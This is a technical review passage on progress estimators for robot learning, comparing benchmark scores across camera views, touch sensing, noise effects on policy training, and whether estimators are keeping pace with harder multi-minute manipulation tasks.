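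To test the effect of the view, the team took 347 videos with partial or insufficient evidence and paired each with a sufficient view of the same attempt. The events and correct answers are the same in both, so only the camera differs. The scores below are Macro-F1, where 1 is perfect. Macro-F1 averages separate accuracy scores for rises and falls, so that the far more common rises don't dominate the average.

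| Evaluator | Sufficient view | Reduced view | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RynnValue, 8B | 0.570 | 0.441 | −0.129 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.466 | 0.337 | −0.129 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.559 | 0.491 | −0.068 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.618 | 0.557 | −0.061 |
| Robometer, 4B | 0.582 | 0.527 | −0.055 |
| Flora-Rewarder, 27B | 0.551 | 0.511 | −0.040 |
| VLAC-Cut, 30B | 0.588 | 0.561 | −0.027 |
| SOLE-R1, 8B | 0.494 | 0.498 | +0.004 |

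(The general-purpose VLMs in this table received each video as a whole sequence.)

With a reduced view, scores fell for 24 of the 26 evaluators, by about 0.05 on average. The loss is modest, probably because all but six of the reduced views still show part of the evidence. Some of the loss may come from the camera angle itself, if a model has seen few images taken from a robot's wrist.

### Do models lower their confidence?

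None of the evaluators in RRM-Bench-1K had a way to report that a view was insufficient, so the results show only what progress estimates they gave when the task was not visible.

Liang and colleagues tested this on 22 videos that show no evidence of the task. In one of two query methods, they gave the general-purpose VLMs two observations a second apart and asked whether progress had risen or fallen. Six of the seven VLMs answered "risen" for 55% to 99% of the changes. The prompt required them to pick a direction even if the images were ambiguous, so these answers don't prove that the VLMs were confident.

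In the other setup, the VLM received the whole video and gave each observation a value from 0 to 100, and it could repeat a value from one observation to the next. The VLMs kept their estimates almost constant, raising them on at most 7.2% of the changes. That is sensible when nothing relevant is visible, although the direction test counts it as an error. A flat estimate is still a problem for a monitor, because it could mean either that the camera can't see the work or that the robot has stalled.

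An estimator can also score a success as a failure when the camera misses a key step. In one video, a robot opens a drawer, puts a bottle opener inside and closes it. Claude Opus 5.5's final progress estimate was 1.00 with the front camera, which shows every step, but 0.04 with the wrist camera, which faces the drawer front and doesn't show the placement. A policy trained on the wrist-camera estimate would get almost no credit for doing the task correctly.

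Jev 1.14 returns a probability for each possible answer, which could have shown more directly how sure it was. When it had to choose a direction for the videos without evidence, it chose "risen" 96% of the time. When it received the whole sequence, its estimate rose on 59% of the changes in these videos, compared with 89% for sufficient views of the same attempts. It did respond to the missing evidence, but these percentages only count the direction of its answers and don't show how sure it was.

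*Robo-Dopamine* includes an optional check that comes closer to a measure of confidence. Tan and colleagues compare the model's start-anchored estimate F with its goal-anchored estimate B by calculating

d = |B − F| / mean(F, B)

and give the new estimate a weight of exp(−α × d²), where α sets how strongly disagreement counts. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) If the two estimates disagree, the system stays close to its previous value. This should help in unfamiliar scenes, where Tan and colleagues expect the estimates to diverge. It would not help with a peg that rests on the rim but looks seated. Both estimates depend on the same misleading image, so they could agree at 0.97 and 0.99 and receive nearly full weight.

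### What extra cameras recover

Adding cameras helped most of the specialised models in RRM-Bench-1K that accept several views. On attempts with three cameras, the four Robo-Dopamine models gained 0.07 to 0.10 in Macro-F1 and SOLE-R1 gained 0.05. All five models scored better with a reduced main view plus the other two cameras than with a sufficient view alone. The other cameras therefore captured the missing evidence, and the models could use it.

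The Robo-Dopamine gains are partly an artefact of the comparison. These models have three image slots, and the single-view test filled all three with the same picture, which is not their normal input. Flora-Rewarder, which received the views tiled into one image, did not gain. Swapping the main camera also changed every model's answers more often than rerunning the same input did.

Tan and colleagues compared one camera view with several on 180 recordings of real robots, split equally between successes, partial successes and failures. The table shows how many of the 60 recordings per task each estimator classified correctly.

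| Estimator | Stacking blocks | Folding a shirt | Clearing a desk | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-Dopamine, several views | 56 | 54 | 57 | 92.8% |
| Robo-Dopamine, one view | 50 | 50 | 51 | 83.9% |
| GPT-5 | 51 | 48 | 52 | 83.9% |
| GVL | 25 | 27 | 15 | 37.2% |
| VLAC, 2B | 19 | 21 | 21 | 33.9% |

With the extra views, the model got a net 16 more recordings right. Tan and colleagues explain that when a hand covers the block during stacking, another camera can confirm where the block went. The single view can't be the main reason GVL and VLAC did poorly, though they also blame it, because their own model did far better than either with one view.

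Using several camera views also raised the average VOC on densely sampled video from 0.89 to 0.94. Errors within a subtask barely change VOC, so this gain is only weak evidence that the model can follow the last millimetres of an insertion.

The evidence on high-precision work comes from policies. Tan and colleagues trained robots to insert a square block, complete a circuit and put the cap on a pen, after adapting the estimator to each task with one human demonstration. Each policy had 20 trials.

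| Task | Imitation of 50 demonstrations | Reinforcement learning with Robo-Dopamine |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a square block | 7 | 19 |
| Complete a circuit | 5 | 20 |
| Cap a pen | 8 | 19 |

These results show that a camera-based estimate can support precise manipulation, at least on these tasks. They don't show how much the extra cameras contributed, because no policy was trained with the single-view estimator. Much of the gain probably came from letting the robot practise. Across eight real tasks, including these, imitation learning reached 9.8%, reinforcement learning with a success-or-failure reward reached 68.0%, and Robo-Dopamine reached 95.2%.

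The most direct evidence on insertion is a single recording for which Tan and colleagues plotted their progress estimate against human annotations. The estimate dropped sharply for misaligned and incorrect insertions and became high only near success, and it followed the annotations more closely than VLAC's did. One recording can't establish how often the estimator would detect a peg resting on the rim of the hole.

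Robo-Dopamine also declares success once estimated progress reaches 0.95. Its training labels give every segment of a task equal weight, so on a nine-step task a perfect estimate would reach 0.95 when the last step was 55% complete. If that step were an insertion, a peg resting on the rim with the step 60% complete would count as a success. On long tasks, a threshold on whole-task progress can therefore accept a failed final contact even when the progress estimate is correct.

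### Evidence the model receives but doesn't use

When two models get different results from the same video, the difference must come from how they use it. Liang and colleagues counted how many of 34 failed attempts each model scored at least as high as a typical success on the same task. In these attempts, the robot made the right motion without the right effect, or broke part of the instruction, for example by choosing the wrong destination. The share was 3% for Flora-Rewarder, 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9% for Robometer, but 50% for VLAC-Cut, 56% for TOPReward and 72% for VLAC's 8-billion-parameter model.

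Each model's scores for failures were compared with its own scores for successes, so a model could not do well by giving low scores to everything. The videos must have contained evidence of most of these failures, but several models made little use of it. In one video, a robot tilts a watering can without watering the plant, and six of the nine evaluators plotted kept or raised their progress estimates afterwards.

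On this benchmark, evaluators also seem to lose more by failing to use the evidence they see than by having a reduced view. With sufficient views, Macro-F1 ranges from 0.16 to 0.62 across the 26 evaluators, a far wider spread than the average loss of 0.05 from reducing the view. The lowest scores exaggerate this spread because they come from models whose estimates rarely change, which the test counts as errors. But even the best evaluator is well below a perfect score of 1 when the camera shows everything it needs. When GPT-6.1 Sol judged pairs of observations, it gained 0.086 from seeing three views together, even when each was sufficient alone.

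This balance could be different for a workshop robot. RRM-Bench-1K excludes states that no camera can show, and those states may determine whether fastening or insertion succeeds.

### Joint positions, force and touch

Most robots already measure their joint positions, which can reveal some of what a camera misses. The gap between the fingers shows whether the gripper has closed on a part or on nothing, and the height of the hand can show whether a peg it is holding has gone down the last 2 mm. Once the robot lets go, its joint positions no longer provide any information about the part.

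Liang and colleagues' inventory lists the robot's own body state as an input for only ten of its 114 methods, including SARM, SARM2 and ViVa. The count is slightly low because ARM also uses joint positions, but its entry doesn't list them. The inventory doesn't measure how much joint data helps. ViVa's ablation doesn't either, because it removed the model's prediction of future joint positions rather than the measured positions.

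The inventory's list of input types doesn't include force or touch. The inventory covers only methods that use a large pretrained model, so it leaves out *TaRL* (2026), which learns to estimate progress from touch. *TaRL* takes as input a sequence of maps showing how the surface of a touch sensor deforms. It learns from both successful and failed demonstrations, so it can learn which patterns of contact don't advance the task.

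Adding TaRL as a reward raised a policy's success rate from 34% to 56% at threading a nut in simulation, and from 37% to 97% at picking up a cube with a real robot. Adding a visual reward as well improved performance further. One would expect vision to complement touch, since touch gives no information while the hand is moving through empty space and can't show which of nine screws comes next. However, these policy results don't show how finely TaRL can measure a nut's progress along its thread.

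*DexTaG* (2026) gives a closer comparison between measured contact and contact inferred from position. It uses hand-designed rewards to train a robot hand to follow recorded movements. One reward is for keeping the fingertips close to the object when the recording shows contact. The team identified contact either from touch measurements or by assuming it whenever a fingertip was within 20 mm of the object. The table shows how much of each movement the hand completed, averaged over five training runs.

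| Reward | Marker pen | Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Measured contact, plus similarity to the recorded touch pattern | 87.5% | 76.8% |
| Measured contact | 64.5% | 62.2% |
| Contact inferred from distance | 48.6% | 29.9% |
| No touch-based reward | about 40% | 24.2% |

The hand's policy received touch input in all four versions, so the differences come from training. Fingertip position was a poor substitute for contact information, but the 20 mm limit is loose, and a tighter one might have done better. In the two lower-scoring versions, the critic, the part of the training system that predicts future reward, also lacked the recorded touch pattern, which may have added to the gap.

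Experiments with policies show the value of touch on more tasks, but they test how well a robot acts rather than how well it judges progress. *TouchWorld* (2026) found that, across six tasks, removing touch hurt its policy more than any other change it tested. In *TF²-Steering* (2026), removing touch lowered the average score on real tasks from 72.3% to 61.7%. A version that used touch only to correct actions afterwards did no better, scoring 61.3%.

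*Interaction Latents as Actions for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) also found that it matters where touch enters the system. Its model first learns a compact description of physical interaction, then uses it to choose actions. Leaving touch out of the first step lowered success by 30 percentage points on peeling and 27 on cutting, even though the policy still received touch readings. A progress estimator could similarly fail to benefit from a touch sensor if training did not teach it to use the signal.

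Images may also carry more information about contact than estimators currently extract. *PredTac* (Fan and Guo, 2026) trained a model to predict touch readings from camera images and the robot's state, using a real touch sensor only during training. A policy then used these predictions on three contact-rich tasks. Rearranging the predicted contact while keeping the same values lowered success at turning a valve by 10.7 percentage points, so the policy was using where the contact occurred. The method can't recover differences that appear in neither input, so it would predict the same touch for a loose screw and a tight one if their images and joint readings were the same.

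A system without touch can still look more carefully before it grips or releases a part. *Reasoning on Call* (Cen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) pairs a progress monitor based on Robometer with a slower model that reviews the scene. The monitor treats a subtask as stalled if its estimate moves by no more than 0.1 over 64 steps, so a slow but successful insertion could trigger a false alarm. Separately, whenever the policy is about to close the gripper or release a part, the slower model checks that the robot has the right object and that the parts are in the right position, regardless of the progress estimate. This check could catch a misaligned peg before the robot lets go, but it could not detect that a screw needs another quarter turn.

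## What does a coarse progress estimate cost the policy that learns from it?

A policy that learns from a progress estimator usually learns from changes in the estimate rather than its level. If the estimate rises while the robot turns a screw, training makes those actions more likely, and if it falls, training ignores them or makes them less likely. On a long task, progress changes very little in any one second, so an estimator can be accurate over the whole task and still be wrong about whether the last second helped.

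### From estimates to training signals

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded actions. In the weighted version, actions count for more if progress follows them. In the SARM paper, Chen and colleagues measure the change

r = P(t + Δ) − P(t)

where P is the estimate and Δ is 25 actions, or 0.83 seconds. They turn r into a weight w as follows:

- If r is above 0.01, w is 1.
- If r is between 0 and 0.01, w is (r − μ + 2σ)/(4σ), limited to the range from 0 to 1. Here μ and σ are the running mean and standard deviation of all the changes.
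- If r is negative, w is 0.

The policy then minimises the weighted average imitation error, Σ(w × imitation error)/Σw. A robot whose progress rises by 0.01 in 0.83 seconds would finish in about a minute and a half, a pace that only the fastest 5% of the demonstrations reached.

Cao and colleagues use a similar rule for Grana, but they compare neighbouring frames, 1/30 of a second apart, and allow only the weights 1, 0.5 and 0. A policy's action gets a weight of 1 if the estimate rises by more than 0.005 of a subtask, a pace that would complete the subtask in 6.7 seconds. It gets a weight of 0 if the estimate falls by more than 0.002 of a subtask. The thresholds for human actions are slightly closer to zero.

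In reinforcement learning, the change becomes a reward. Cao and colleagues reward each block of 20 actions with

R(t) = Σ 0.997^j × [P(t + j + 1) − P(t + j)], for j = 0 to 19

If the factor 0.997 were 1, the intermediate estimates would cancel and leave P(t + 20) − P(t). The learning algorithm uses these rewards to estimate each block's advantage, which is how much better the block is than what the policy usually does in that situation. It then shifts the policy towards blocks with a higher advantage.

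### When noise drowns the change

A robot working at a steady pace completes 0.067 of a 15-second task every second, but only 0.003 of a 300-second task. Suppose the estimator's errors have a standard deviation of 0.034 on both tasks, which is about Grana's RMSE on the airplane after adapting to 15 recordings. If the errors at the start and end of a one-second interval are independent, the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.034, or 0.048.

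The true change in progress is 1.4 times this noise on the short task and 0.07 times on the long one. If the errors are normally distributed, the estimate would move in the right direction 92% of the time on the short task but only 53% on the long one, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Real errors one second apart are probably correlated, because the images look almost the same. The shared part of the error cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other. If the errors have correlation ρ, the noise in the difference is 0.034 × √(2(1 − ρ)). The table shows how much this helps, using calculated rather than measured values.

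| Correlation between errors | Noise in the difference | Right direction, 15-second task | Right direction, 300-second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.048 | 92% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 0.015 | over 99.9% | 59% |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | over 99.9% | 76% |
| 0.999 | 0.0015 | over 99.9% | 99% |

On the long task, the correlation has to reach about 0.995 before the true change matches the noise.

RMSE alone is not enough to predict whether an estimator will help a policy. A constant offset of 0.034 and frame-to-frame noise of 0.034 give the same RMSE, but only the noise obscures the changes in progress between frames on a long task.

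Grana weights actions by the rise in estimated progress between neighbouring frames, so the reliability of its weights depends on how strongly the errors on those frames are correlated. With 100 labelled recordings, its RMSE on the airplane was 0.262 subtasks, about 50 times the rise needed for full weight. If the errors were independent, the weights would be nearly random. The correlation would have to be about 0.9998 for the noise in the measured rise to shrink to the size of that threshold. That may be realistic for frames 1/30 of a second apart, but RMSE doesn't measure the correlation.

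A longer gap between the two estimates makes the signal stronger. Estimates 20 seconds apart on the 300-second task differ by 0.067, as much as estimates one second apart on the short task. But every action in those 20 seconds then gets the same credit, including a slip and its correction. Training on more data also helps, because random errors partly average out over many similar moments, though errors that always go in the same direction remain.

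The harm to the policy also depends on how the estimate loses resolution. Under Grana's rule, an estimator that stays flat within each subtask gives almost every action a weight of 0.5, which is practically the same as unweighted imitation. An estimator with large independent errors gives about half the actions full weight and the rest none, so the policy imitates a random half of the data. In both cases, the policy gains nothing from the estimator but learns little that is wrong. An estimate that keeps rising while a screw slips does more damage, because it gives full weight to the actions during the slip.

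### T-shirt folding

In the SARM paper, Chen and colleagues trained four policies to fold T-shirts, all starting from π0. They had 200 hours of demonstrations, 20 of them from recordings shorter than two minutes. The table shows successes out of 12 after 40,000 training steps.

| Training | Data | Starting from a flat shirt | Starting from a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 200 hours | 1 | 0 |
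| Unweighted, short recordings only | 20 hours | 7 | 0 |
| ReWiND weights | 200 hours | 6 | 3 |
| SARM weights | 200 hours | 10 | 8 |

The policy succeeded on 83% of flat shirts and 67% of crumpled ones when it learned from SARM's estimates, but on only 50% and 25% when it learned from ReWiND's. Both runs used the same data and weighting rule, so the estimator was the only intended difference. SARM also led halfway through training, by 7 to 1 on flat shirts and 6 to 1 on crumpled ones.

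On flat shirts, ReWiND's weights did no better than discarding every recording longer than two minutes, which requires no estimator. The weights did seem to help with crumpled shirts, where the policy trained with them succeeded three times and the policy trained on short recordings never did. A coarse estimate may therefore have some value where a simple filter fails, though three successes are weak evidence.

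### Airplane and car assembly

Cao and colleagues tested Grana's weights on the nine-step airplane and the ten-step red car. For each task, they started with a policy that had learned from 20 demonstrations and succeeded 25% of the time. They ran two rounds of training:

1. In the first round, they added 12 recordings in which a person corrected the policy as it worked. They trained new policies with Grana's weights, with SARM2's weights and without weights.
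2. In the second round, they started from the best policy of the first and replaced the 12 corrected recordings with 12 of its own successful runs. This time they compared only Grana's weights with no weights.

| Successes out of 12 | Unweighted | SARM2 weights | Grana weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane, first round | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Red car, first round | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Airplane, second round | 6 | – | 9 |
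| Red car, second round | 5 | – | 8 |

SARM2's weights brought no visible benefit. With 100 labelled recordings, its RMSE was 0.461 subtasks on the airplane and 0.472 on the car, compared with 0.262 and 0.319 for Grana. The lack of benefit is consistent with SARM2's estimates being too coarse to separate useful actions from wasted ones, but a gap of two or three successes could also be luck.

In the second round, all 12 new recordings were successes, so a success-or-failure label would have treated them alike. Any benefit from weighting had to come from distinguishing better actions from worse ones within the recordings. The starting policy had 7 successes. Unweighted training produced policies with 6 and 5 successes, while weighted training produced policies with 9 and 8.

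### Insertion, tube transfer and planning

Cao and colleagues used Grana without any labels from the target tasks for offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns only from existing recordings. Each estimator scored the same 50 recordings of a star insertion and 45 of a three-step transfer of tubes from a box to a rack. With Grana's rewards, the policy inserted the star in 13 of 20 trials and moved the tubes in 8 of 12, compared with 10 of 20 and 5 of 12 with the best competing rewards.

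The team also compared these results with each estimator's RMSE on the 50 held-out tasks. Across four estimators, a lower RMSE went with equal or higher success on both tasks. This suggests that RMSE is useful for choosing which estimators to try first, even though it doesn't measure the correlation between errors. Four estimators are too few to establish a reliable relationship.

Planning can tolerate more error in the estimate than weighting can. Planning with Grana raised the robot's successes on the toy tractor assembly from two of ten to nine. Grana compared predicted outcomes from the same starting point, so an error that affects them all equally doesn't change which one looks best. The outcomes were also 1.6 seconds ahead, which gave differences more time to appear than the 1/30 of a second in the weighting rule. The test included no other estimator, so it doesn't show how much worse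 the robot would have done with a coarser one.

### Learning from the robot's own attempts

The SARM2 paper compares reward sources more directly. Chen and colleagues trained a policy on demonstrations of folding shorts and cleaning a whiteboard, then improved it through three rounds of practice, with a separate version for each reward source. They fine-tuned SARM2 and Robometer on the same labelled attempts beforehand.

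| Reward | Flat shorts (of 12) | Crumpled shorts (of 12) | Whiteboard (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| Success or failure only | 7 | 2 | 11 |
| Robometer | 10 | 5 | 13 |
| SARM2 | 12 | 8 | 18 |

Policies trained on Robometer's coarser estimates did better on all three tests than policies trained on success or failure alone, but not as well as those trained on SARM2's estimates. In the attempts that Chen and colleagues plotted, Robometer's estimate often rose while the robot was struggling and stayed flat while it was making progress. They argue that such curves can push the policy in the wrong direction. The robots also collected their own practice data, so an early difference between policies could grow from round to round.

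A coarse estimate can be worse than none. Robometer's reward did worse than a simple success-or-failure reward on Yang and colleagues' handover task, and GVL's weights reduced success on the drawer and gear tasks.

The crumpled shorts give the clearest example of lost resolution affecting a policy. With SARM2, the robot folded flat shorts every time but succeeded on only 8 of 12 crumpled ones. Flattening them often takes several attempts, and Chen and colleagues say their model's estimates are too coarse to show reliably whether each attempt leaves the cloth flatter. The reward barely changes or becomes noisy, especially early on, so the policy can't learn which pulls helped. They also blame the small and uneven set of demonstrations (20 hours) and the many shapes of crumpled cloth, so coarse rewards may explain only part of the gap.

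Combining progress with the final outcome can limit the damage, because the outcome doesn't depend on the estimator's resolution. When Chen and colleagues trained a policy on demonstrations with both signals, it folded 7 of 12 flat shorts, compared with 5 using progress alone and 4 using the outcome alone. On crumpled shorts, adding the outcome made no difference.

### What a dozen trials can show

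With 12 trials per policy, only very large differences can be distinguished from chance. If one policy succeeds six times, the other must succeed all 12 times for Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, to give a p-value below 0.05. A laboratory would need about 58 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement in success rate from 50% to 75%.

The next table gives approximate p-values for the main comparisons. Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two policies were equally good.

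| Comparison | Successes | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| SARM against unweighted, crumpled shirts | 8 against 0 of 12 | 0.001 |
| SARM against ReWiND, flat shirts | 10 against 6 of 12 | 0.19 |
| SARM against ReWiND, crumpled shirts | 8 against 3 of 12 | 0.10 |
| Grana against unweighted, airplane, first round | 7 against 5 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grana against unweighted, airplane, second round | 9 against 6 of 12 | 0.40 |
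| Grana against best competitor, tube transfer | 8 against 5 of 12 | 0.41 |
| Planning with Grana against no planning | 9 against 2 of 10 | 0.005 |

Pooling trials strengthens some results. SARM's advantage over ReWiND has a p-value of about 0.02 across both kinds of shirt, and SARM2's advantage over Robometer has a p-value of about 0.02 across the three tests on shorts and whiteboards. Across four comparisons, Grana succeeds in 31 of 48 trials and unweighted imitation in 21 of 48, a difference with a p-value of about 0.07.

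These tests account only for chance variation between trials of a trained policy. Training the same policy again with a different random seed could also change the result, and more trials of the same policy wouldn't show that. The evidence that good weights beat no weights on T-shirts is therefore strong for these particular policies, but the evidence that Grana's finer estimates beat SARM2's is still weak.

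### The value function in π*0.6

The largest of these experiments in robot practice comes from Physical Intelligence, the company behind *π*0.6*, whose value function V predicts the negative of the number of remaining steps. While improving a policy on a particular task, Amin and colleagues calculate the advantage over the next 50 steps, or one second:

A = −50 + V(t + 50) − V(t)

V here is measured in steps, before division by the length of the longest episode. If the robot works at the expected pace, V rises by 50 and the advantage is zero. If dropping a cup adds 20 seconds of work, V falls by 950 and the advantage is −1,000.

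During training, the policy receives each recorded action with the label "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", but not the size of the advantage. When the robot later runs, the policy is given the positive label. The team usually sets the threshold so that about 40% of the policy's recorded actions count as positive, and it always marks human corrections as positive. Noise in the value function therefore matters mainly for actions close to the threshold.

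When a task's longest episode lasts 200 seconds, one second of steady work changes the normalised value by 0.005, the width of one of the value function's 201 bins. When the longest episode lasts 600 seconds, one second changes the value by a third of a bin. The value function can express changes smaller than a bin because it averages over its bins, but these are harder to detect than a dropped cup, which moves the value by 20 bins on the 200-second task.

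Amin and colleagues compared the final policies with versions fine-tuned only on demonstrations:

| Task | Time limit | Effect of learning from practice |
|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 s | 50% more successes per hour |
| Fold a button-up shirt | 500 s | more than twice as many successes per hour, about half the failures |
| Make a double espresso | 200 s | more than twice as many successes per hour, about half the failures |
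| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 s | about twice as many successes per hour |

Box assembly, the task with the longest time limit, needed the most data. Successes per hour fell after the first round of practice and doubled only after the second, with each round adding 960 attempts. The T-shirt task improved steadily with 300 attempts per round. A weaker signal per second could explain the difference, but so could the difficulty of handling cardboard.

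A policy's performance also depends on how it learns from the estimates. With the same T-shirt data and value function, policies trained with two standard methods, weighted imitation and a policy-gradient method, had far fewer successes per hour than the policy trained with positive and negative labels. Poor results with an estimator can therefore come from the learning method as well as from coarse estimates.

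These results show that a value function can support learning on tasks lasting several minutes, but they don't isolate its contribution. The final policies also benefited from extra practice data and, on some tasks, human corrections, and Amin and colleagues didn't train a version with a coarser value function. Lv and colleagues came closer to that test by training some policies with ViVa and others with a value model that follows the *π*0.6* design. The policies trained with ViVa succeeded more often.

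## Are progress estimators falling behind the policies they score?

Once a policy folds shirts reliably, people give it a harder task, which also needs a progress estimator. Estimators could improve every year and still fall behind if task difficulty increases faster.

### What a widening gap would mean

Let E(y, z) be the error of the estimators available in year y on the tasks that policies attempt in year z. Estimators are falling behind if E(y, y) grows from year to year. Suppose 2025's estimators have an error of 0.15 on 2025's tasks, and 2026's estimators have an error of 0.10 on those same tasks but 0.20 on 2026's tasks. A benchmark from 2025 would show an improvement, even though the estimates that laboratories rely on had become less accurate.

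Measuring whether estimators are falling behind requires a new set of tasks each year, all evaluated with the same error measure, the same rule for drawing the reference curve and the same amount of labelled data. The tests of Grana, TOPReward, RoboValue and RRM-Bench-1K all date from 2026, and none has been repeated on a later year's tasks. Any claim about the trend in E(y, y) is therefore an inference from indirect evidence.

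Liang and colleagues used RRM-Bench-1K to compare the original Robo-Dopamine with a preview of version 2.0 on the same videos of real policies, so the tasks stay fixed while the estimator changes. VOC here is the Pearson correlation between estimated progress and elapsed time on successful runs, and the F1 score for falls in progress penalises both missed falls and false alarms.

| Model | VOC, one view | F1 for falls, one view | F1 for falls, several views | Macro-F1, one view | Macro-F1, several views |
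|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-Dopamine, 3B | 0.324 | 0.202 | 0.242 | 0.384 | 0.483 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 preview, 4B | 0.598 | 0.242 | 0.316 | 0.483 | 0.569 |

The newer model is better on every measure, but its ordering improved by 85% and its detection of falls by only 20% to 31%. With one view, its Macro-F1 is barely higher than that of a predictor that always predicts "risen", which would score about 0.47 because nine in ten changes in this benchmark are rises.

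### What policies attempt now

In 2024, Ma and colleagues trained ALOHA policies to open drawers, remove gears and fold a dress. A year later, *π*0.6* made espresso and assembled boxes with a time limit of ten minutes. The most relevant example from 2026 is GR00T-2, an NVIDIA policy that predicts video of the results of its actions. Cao and colleagues used it for the airplane and red car assemblies, which take three to five minutes.

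The assemblies take no more time than the box task, but they require inserting small screws and tightening them with a drill. These three examples from different laboratories show that multi-minute tasks with precise steps are now ordinary test cases, but they don't establish a trend in difficulty.

Policies are also attempting more kinds of task without task-specific preparation. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang et al., 2026) studied GPT-6 Astra as a robot policy on 12 benchmarks, with no demonstrations of the tasks and no fine-tuning on them. The model receives camera images and an instruction, then writes numerical targets for the arm and gripper as text. Some of the benchmarks require tight-tolerance fits, where misalignment was the most common failure.

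To analyse these runs, Du and colleagues had the policy output the purpose of each action, and a second copy of GPT-6 Astra judged whether the action had achieved it. Of the successful episodes, 49.8% contained at least one failed action. Later actions repaired 38.9% of the failures within ten moves and 57.7% by the end of the episode. Episodes with one or two failed actions succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 75.1% for episodes with none.

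A failed action doesn't always lose progress. A missed grasp may leave the robot where it was, so the correct progress curve would stay flat rather than fall. The labels might also be biased because the same model acted and judged the actions, although its judgments agreed closely with human labels on 400 actions. Even so, a successful run by this policy often looks quite different from a clean demonstration.

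### The case for a gap

General-purpose estimators learn mostly from short tasks. Cao and colleagues describe Grana's 200 pretraining tasks as mostly short-horizon, so a long task is very different from most of what it learned from. Without any recordings of the red car, Grana's estimate was off by 1.38 subtasks.

*Robometer* trains on far more data, from 21 kinds of robot, but it outputs a probability distribution over only ten progress bins. Its estimate is the average over those bins, so it can fall between them. Still, neighbouring bins are about a tenth of the scale apart, and one step of an eighteen-step assembly covers about half that distance, so the training target doesn't give each step its own bin.

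Larger models may not solve the problem. Liang and colleagues found that a larger reward model scored about the same as a smaller one in the same series. They attribute the remaining errors more to training data, queries and camera views than to scale.

Each new long task also needs its own preparation. Grana needs an ordered list of subtasks and, to reach its published accuracy on long assemblies, at least 15 labelled recordings. This is little work for one task, but 100 new four-minute tasks would take about 100 hours of robot recordings and 150 hours of annotation, not counting the work of adapting the estimator to a different robot.

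Estimators also become less accurate when the robot changes. Cao and colleagues took estimators they had adapted to the airplane on one robot, YAM, and fine-tuned them with 10 recordings of the same assembly on another, Tianji. Grana's error on the new robot was 0.452 subtasks, compared with 0.308 on the original robot after 15 recordings. SARM2's was 1.167, compared with 0.498. The job and the list of subtasks hadn't changed, so a new robot alone can undo much of the benefit of adaptation.

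The starting policy for each assembly learned from 20 demonstrations, while the version of Grana that then weighted the policy's training data had learned from 100 labelled recordings of the same task. A laboratory that copied this procedure would therefore need five times as many recordings for the estimator as for the first policy. But the policy had extensive earlier training, and Cao and colleagues didn't test whether the 15-recording version of Grana would have worked as well.

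Tests on clean demonstrations can hide these problems. In RRM-Bench-1K, true progress drops at least once in more than half of the executions. The best F1 score for detecting those drops is 0.366, from GPT-6.1 Sol when it sees the whole sequence of observations. It detects 24% of the drops, and 74% of the drops it reports are real. A policy that often needs a second attempt will produce many drops of the kind that even this model usually misses.

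### The case against a gap

The best evidence that estimators are keeping up comes from Grana, which Cao and colleagues tested on 50 held-out tasks without any labels. Its RMSE was 0.180, 20.7% lower than the 0.227 of Robometer, the best competing model.

They also pretrained Grana on 15, 30 and 200 tasks, with the same amount of computation each time. The error on the 50 unseen tasks was 35.3% smaller with 200 pretraining tasks than with 15, which implies an error of about 0.278 with 15 tasks.

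The next table converts these errors into resolution using the earlier rule of thumb of 2.3 times the standard deviation. It treats the whole RMSE as random noise.

| Estimator | RMSE on unseen tasks | Difference in progress needed for 95% correct ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Grana, pretrained on 15 tasks | 0.278 | 0.65 |
| Robometer | 0.227 | 0.53 |
| Grana, pretrained on 200 tasks | 0.180 | 0.42 |

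An estimator that always answered 0.5 would have an RMSE of 0.289 if progress were spread evenly over the scale. Grana did hardly better than that with 15 pretraining tasks, so most of its ability on unfamiliar tasks comes from the extra pretraining tasks. But at a resolution of 0.42, it still can't reliably do much more than tell an early moment from a late one.

If adding more tasks kept bringing the same proportional gain, halving the error again would take about 12,000 tasks. That extrapolation goes well beyond the data, and better labels or a better base model could make it irrelevant.

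Pretraining on short tasks also helped on long ones. On the airplane and red car tasks, it reduced Grana's error after adaptation by 15.8% to 28.3%, with either 15 or 100 recordings. In SARM2, pretraining reduced the error with 15 recordings but raised it by 2% to 4% with 100. With 15 recordings of each task, Grana was more accurate than any competing model with 100. Keeping up with policies would require estimators to learn each new long task from much less labelled data, and reusing what they learned on short tasks can therefore help.

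### Zero-shot ordering has improved

The other evidence against a gap comes from general-purpose VLMs without robot-specific training. In September 2025, the open models among these looked far from ready. *OpenGVL* (2025) applied the GVL procedure to many VLMs and found that open models reached only about 70% of closed models' performance at putting frames in order. The test used expert demonstrations and a single prompt template.

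TOPReward, published a few months later, suggests that much of the weakness came from how people queried the open models. Chen and colleagues compared the two query methods on 33 Open X-Embodiment datasets (20 episodes each) and on ManiRewardBench, their own collection of real-robot recordings. The table shows VOC for the VLMs used zero-shot and, for reference, for Robometer, which was trained on robot data.

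| VLM | Query method | Open X-Embodiment | ManiRewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 8B (open) | GVL | 0.218 | 0.316 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B (open) | TOPReward | 0.874 | 0.942 |
| Molmo2, 8B (open) | GVL | −0.019 | −0.003 |
| Molmo2, 8B (open) | TOPReward | 0.525 | 0.619 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | GVL | 0.572 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | TOPReward | 0.430 | – |
| Robometer, 4B | its own progress output | 0.838 | 0.858 |

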